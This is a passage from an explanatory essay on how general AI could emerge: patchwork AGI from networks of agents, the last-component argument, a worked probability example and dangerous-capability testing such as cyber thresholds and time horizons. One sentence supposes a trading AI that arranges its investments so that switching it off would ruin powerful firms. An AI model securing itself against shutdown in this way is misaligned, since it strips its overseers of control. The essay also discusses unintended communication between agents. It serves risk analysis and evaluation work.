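Finally, many systems could become general together even if none is general alone. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. It has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth write code that analyses the trend, then combines the results. They compare such a group to a research institution, which can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

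They expect developers to move in this direction for economic reasons. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each task to the right one. Standard protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make agents easier to connect. General intelligence will take longer to emerge from the network if connecting agents stays expensive, because the agents will have fewer connections. If connecting them becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards.

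The change could be gradual, as agents with new skills join the network. It could also be sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up tasks and assigns them. Tomašev and colleagues think the change might happen without an orchestrator, if agents can find each other and buy each other's services. The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

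A network of agents producing a financial report is weak evidence that a network can be general, because the steps are familiar. To solve an unfamiliar problem, something in the network has to identify the problem's parts and work out which agents can handle them. An orchestrator that could do this for any problem might already need most of the components of general intelligence. Agents also cannot share every component. One agent can look up a fact for another, but it cannot add to the other's working memory capacity during a calculation. If all the agents are copies of one model, they have the same weaknesses, except where their tools differ.

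A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the most complex tasks that groups of agents can complete, and checking whether groups in many fields routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone. They would also look for small clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. These checks require access to records that belong to many companies.

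### Whether the last component would make a sudden difference

On any of these routes, a system might seem harmless until shortly before it becomes general. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines that programmers lack one key insight for a long time while they perfect everything else. When they find it, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level".

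Suppose a system's performance is the product of five component scores between 0 and 1. If four scores are 0.9 and one is 0.01, performance is about 0.007 and the system looks useless. Raising only the lowest score to 0.9 increases performance ninetyfold, to about 0.59.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's general equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

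Bostrom describes another way in which recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve, could seem to drop suddenly. Suppose people always use the better of two programs. One scores 50 and gains a point a year, while the other scores 10 and doubles every year. Users see yearly scores of 50, 51, 52 and then 80, because the second program overtakes the first in the third year. The jump seems sudden because nobody was paying attention to the second program while it steadily improved.

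One commenter on the notes objects that a last key insight is conceivable but rarely makes such a difference on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any project, not only AI. The history of neural networks supports this objection, since today's language models took decades of further work even after backpropagation became widely known.

Bostrom also suggests that a human-level AI might improve quickly by reading everything on the internet. Another comment replies that such a system would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models support this reply, since developers trained them on huge amounts of online text when they were still far below human level.

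The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a Robohub article, that dangerous AI would take long and deliberate work to create. He was writing about malevolent AI, which he thought would need to understand the world directly, understand people deeply, and have dexterous hands or other tools. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company, circles over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it does not know that houses or people exist.

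Brooks's main analogy is flight. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling. He thought each of the abilities that malevolent AI would need was much harder to achieve than landing on a branch, and he expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers and, most likely, centuries.

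Most of this is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which also assumes long and deliberate work on everything except the last component. Brooks and Bostrom disagree about whether that component would take decades too. Brooks was right that more computation alone would not be enough, since language models also required new designs and years of work by many people. But those people did not have to build each ability separately. For example, the same general training methods contributed to GPT-5's skill at deduction, planning and theory of mind.

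Brooks's timescale is also uncertain by his own account. He cites a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than non-experts and many people gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concludes that everyone is guessing, which must include his own estimate of "centuries". In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a forum thread about his article, a commenter who seems to have co-written the report agrees with most of the article but would not dismiss a "left-field breakthrough" within 25 years.

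In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler doubts that general capability requires a single system that a last component could complete. He expects it to come from many separate AI services, each performing a limited kind of task, such as translation. One service would develop new ones, such as a translator for a newly discovered language. Without that service, the collection would have broad abilities but couldn't learn new ones. Drexler therefore regards general-purpose agents as one kind of product the collection might offer, not as a necessary step.

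Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains why this would be safer than the agents Bostrom describes. A service maps inputs to outputs in its own field and has no goals in the wider world. It might help with one part of AI research, but people would still have to apply its results and build the next system. Drexler is more cautious. He warns in his report that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he calls for further research on preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

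If Drexler is right, capability grows one service at a time, and Bostrom's sudden jump is less likely. But the collection of services could become general without anyone intending it, because each company would plan only its own service. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's work as a forerunner of their patchwork AGI.

### A worked example

People have used lists of missing parts to think about timing before. *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) reports a conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach about which ingredients AI still lacked and how to improve forecasts. The following calculation uses invented inputs to illustrate how much an estimate can depend on the list.

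Suppose each missing component has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within three years is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488.

If a system needs n such components and they arrive independently, the chance that it has all of them after three years is pⁿ. This is 49 percent for one component, 24 percent for two and 6 percent for four.

The analyst may doubt that all four are really necessary. Let q be the probability that a given candidate is necessary. A candidate holds the system back only if it is necessary and has not arrived, which has a probability of q × (1 − p). If q is 0.5, and whether one candidate is necessary has no bearing on the others, the chance that nothing holds the system back is

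(1 − q × (1 − p))⁴ = (1 − 0.5 × 0.512)⁴ = 0.31.

This 31 percent includes a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) that none of the four candidates is necessary, in which case the system would already be general. If the analyst is sure that it is not general yet, excluding that case lowers the estimate to 26 percent.

The components might also arrive together. If a single new training method would supply all four, and has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, the answer is 49 percent, the same as for one component. Even a modest chance of such a common cause matters. If the analyst gives it a probability of 30 percent and otherwise treats the arrivals as independent, she gets

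0.3 × 0.488 + 0.7 × 0.488⁴ = 0.19,

which is more than three times the 6 percent she would get by assuming independence.

These figures still include arrivals that the developers planned. To find the accidental ones, she multiplies by u, the share of arrivals that are unplanned:

risk of accidental emergence = chance that everything necessary arrives × u.

The last column of the table assumes that u is 0.2.

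| Assumption | Formula | General within three years | Of which unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One necessary component | p | 49% | 9.8% |
| Two necessary components | p² | 24% | 4.8% |
| Four necessary components | p⁴ | 6% | 1.1% |
| Four candidates, each 50% likely to be necessary | (1 − q(1 − p))⁴ | 31% | 6.1% |
| Four components from one cause | p | 49% | 9.8% |

The value of u depends on what counts as an accident. Suppose each of four components has an independent 20 percent chance of arriving unplanned. If an accident means that the last component to arrive was unplanned, u is 0.2. If it means that at least one of the four was unplanned, u is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, which makes the risk about three times as high.

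The example also bears on Bostrom's argument. If four necessary components arrive independently, the average wait for all of them is just under ten years, and for about four and a half of those years a system could be only one component short of general intelligence. Whether it would look weak during that time depends on how much the other three components can do without the missing one.

### How a long list can hide the risk

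The example shows that a long list of supposed requirements can make the risk look far too small. Each added requirement multiplies the estimate by 0.488, so ten requirements bring it below 0.1 percent. Bakshi's list has 23. If systems still lacked all 23 and each had the same chance of arriving, the probability that all of them arrived within three years would be about one in 15 million. If each item is only 50 percent likely to be necessary, the probability that all the necessary ones arrive in that time is about one in 900, which is some 16,000 times higher.

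The answer therefore depends heavily on how certain the analyst is that each entry belongs on the list. Claims that AI needs a particular component have a mixed record, and researchers still disagree about what present systems lack, so she has little reason to be certain about any entry. It makes sense to assign each one a probability of being necessary before multiplying.

Dividing components more finely has a similar effect. An analyst who replaces "memory" with "storing memories" and "retrieving memories", and gives each a 20 percent chance of arriving per year, halves her estimate without learning anything about AI. She could avoid this by checking that the chance of both new components arriving within three years equals the chance she gave the old one. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* suggests that people make this mistake even without a formula, because a problem broken into ten tasks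 feels like ten tasks' worth of effort, although breaking it down was itself progress.

A short list can make the risk look too high if it leaves out a necessary component. Suppose an analyst lists two components and estimates the risk at 24 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that a third, unlisted component is also necessary and just as hard to get, her estimate should be 19 percent.

### What the calculation leaves out

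AI systems can have a component to a greater or lesser degree, so when they have enough of it depends on how much general intelligence requires. Suppose they can remember their work reliably for one day, and this period doubles every year. They will have enough memory in just under three years if general intelligence requires a week of it, but in seven and a half years if it requires six months. Nobody knows how much memory general intelligence requires, and the answer may depend on how good the system's other components are.

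The calculation also assumes that every component on the list has to arrive, although some may be substitutes. Suppose a system already has component A and would become general with either B or C. The chance that at least one of them arrives within three years is

1 − (1 − p)² = 1 − 0.512² = 0.74.

An analyst who thought the system needed both would have estimated 24 percent. Written notes and changes to a model's weights may be substitutes of this kind, as may a better model and a better harness.

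She may also have overlooked another set of components that would be sufficient for general intelligence. If the list of four gives her 6 percent, but there is an independent 10 percent chance that AI becomes general in some way she has not thought of, the total is about 15 percent. Most of the risk then comes from outside the list, and refining the numbers on the list would barely change the total. Checking whether the list is right matters more when the probability it produces is small.

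Other omissions make the estimate too high. The calculation treats a system as general once it has all the components, but engineers may need years to make them work together. The components may also be spread across different companies' systems, in which case no system is general unless someone connects them.

The chance that a missing component will arrive also changes over time. Once most people in the industry agree that a component is missing, companies will put more money and researchers into it, which makes an early arrival more likely but an unplanned one less likely. Several companies are openly working on continual learning, for example, so its arrival would hardly be unplanned, though it might still come earlier than expected or have effects that nobody predicted.

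### Ranges instead of a single probability

With four independent components, raising each one's yearly chance of arrival from 10 to 40 percent raises the chance that all four arrive from 0.5 to 38 percent. If 5 to 50 percent of those cases would be unplanned, the risk of accidental emergence ranges from 0.03 to 19 percent. No evidence described so far would narrow these inputs much, and expert forecasts do not help much either, because the dates from different panels are more than twenty years apart.

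Reporting only the 1.1 percent from the table would hide this uncertainty. An analyst could instead give the range and the assumptions that produce each end. A reader who believes that one training method could supply several components at once would then know to use an estimate near the upper end.

A wide range of estimates can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a company can spend £1 million on extra monitoring that would prevent an accident costing £100 million. On average, the monitoring is worth its price if the chance of the accident is above 1 percent. If everyone's estimates fall between 2 and 19 percent, the company can buy the monitoring without settling who is right. If they run from 0.03 to 19 percent, it first needs to find out whether the chance is above 1 percent. With an unplanned share of 20 percent, the risk passes 1 percent when each component's yearly chance of arriving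 passes about 19 percent, so the company can investigate whether the yearly chance is above that level.

If the company cannot wait for better evidence, it has to give the different estimates some weight. If it considered 0.03 and 19 percent equally plausible, the average would be 9.5 percent, and the monitoring would clearly be worthwhile. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so anyone arguing against the monitoring would have to show that the higher estimate is implausible, not just that the lower one is possible.

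An analyst who chooses the ends of a range can make any risk look alarming by including an extreme assumption, or negligible by leaving out the assumptions she dislikes. If she publishes the formula and the inputs, other people can replace the ones they disagree with.

### Testing for dangerous abilities directly

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing whether a system can already do something specific and dangerous, which doesn't require a list of the components of general intelligence. A system can also be dangerous without being general, and an analyst who watched only for general intelligence would miss it. One comment on *Superintelligence 6* describes a hypothetical stock-trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful firms.

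OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and links them to safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, if it can independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

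On 7 August 2026, about four weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and assessments by experts. Help Net Security reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and encrypted model weights.

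In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI listed the finding among its reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that further tests had convinced it that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

Reaching this conclusion did not require knowing whether Astra had a world model or lasting memory. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, so it had stricter security in place more than three weeks before it was confident that the danger was real. If the later tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, the only harm would have been some delayed work.

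Ruling out an ability is harder than showing that a model has it. One successful attack on a well-protected system is strong evidence of the ability, but a hundred failures are weaker evidence of its absence. A model that succeeds in 3 percent of attempts has a 5 percent chance of failing a hundred times in a row:

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048.

If a hundred attempts all fail, a developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3 percent. To lower this limit to 0.3 percent, she needs about a thousand attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the targets, tools and instructions she used.

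Such tests also come late, since OpenAI could detect the ability only after training a model that had it. The test gave a warning before release, which is less useful if the main danger is an accident inside the company. OpenAI could have had an earlier warning by running the test on copies saved throughout training, but only if the ability developed gradually.

A model's abilities also depend on its tools. OpenAI found that Astra could identify and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". A model that stays below a threshold with one harness may cross it with another, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after each major improvement to the harness. The developer may not hear about improvements made after release.

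A test of one model also does not show what many copies could do together. Developers have begun to examine this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents. But a patchwork AGI might include agents from several companies, in which case no single company could test the whole network.

A threshold for cyberattacks also does not measure general intelligence, because a specialised hacking system could cross it and a general system that knows little about computers might not. Testers can add thresholds for other dangers, but only for those they have thought of.

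### Tasks too long to test

Some researchers measure how long a task an AI system can complete, which covers a wider range of dangers than a test for one kind of attack. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizon on software tasks at under three hours. By May 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

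A simple example shows why such measurements become unreliable. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of eight-hour tasks and 70 percent of 16-hour tasks, and the tester has no tasks longer than that. She has to extrapolate to find the length at which the model would complete half. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles, the answer is about 48 hours. If she used twenty 16-hour tasks, one more success would have raised the model's score on them to 75 percent and the estimate to about 226 hours, nearly five times as long.

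Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create because skilled people have to complete them too. Fifty tasks of 160 hours each would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, if one person did each task once. By the time the tests were ready, they might be too easy for the latest models.

A measurement of "at least 16 hours" shows that a model has passed an eight-hour threshold, but not whether it is below a one-month threshold. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at the one-month threshold would have to decide, as OpenAI did in August, whether to introduce them because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.
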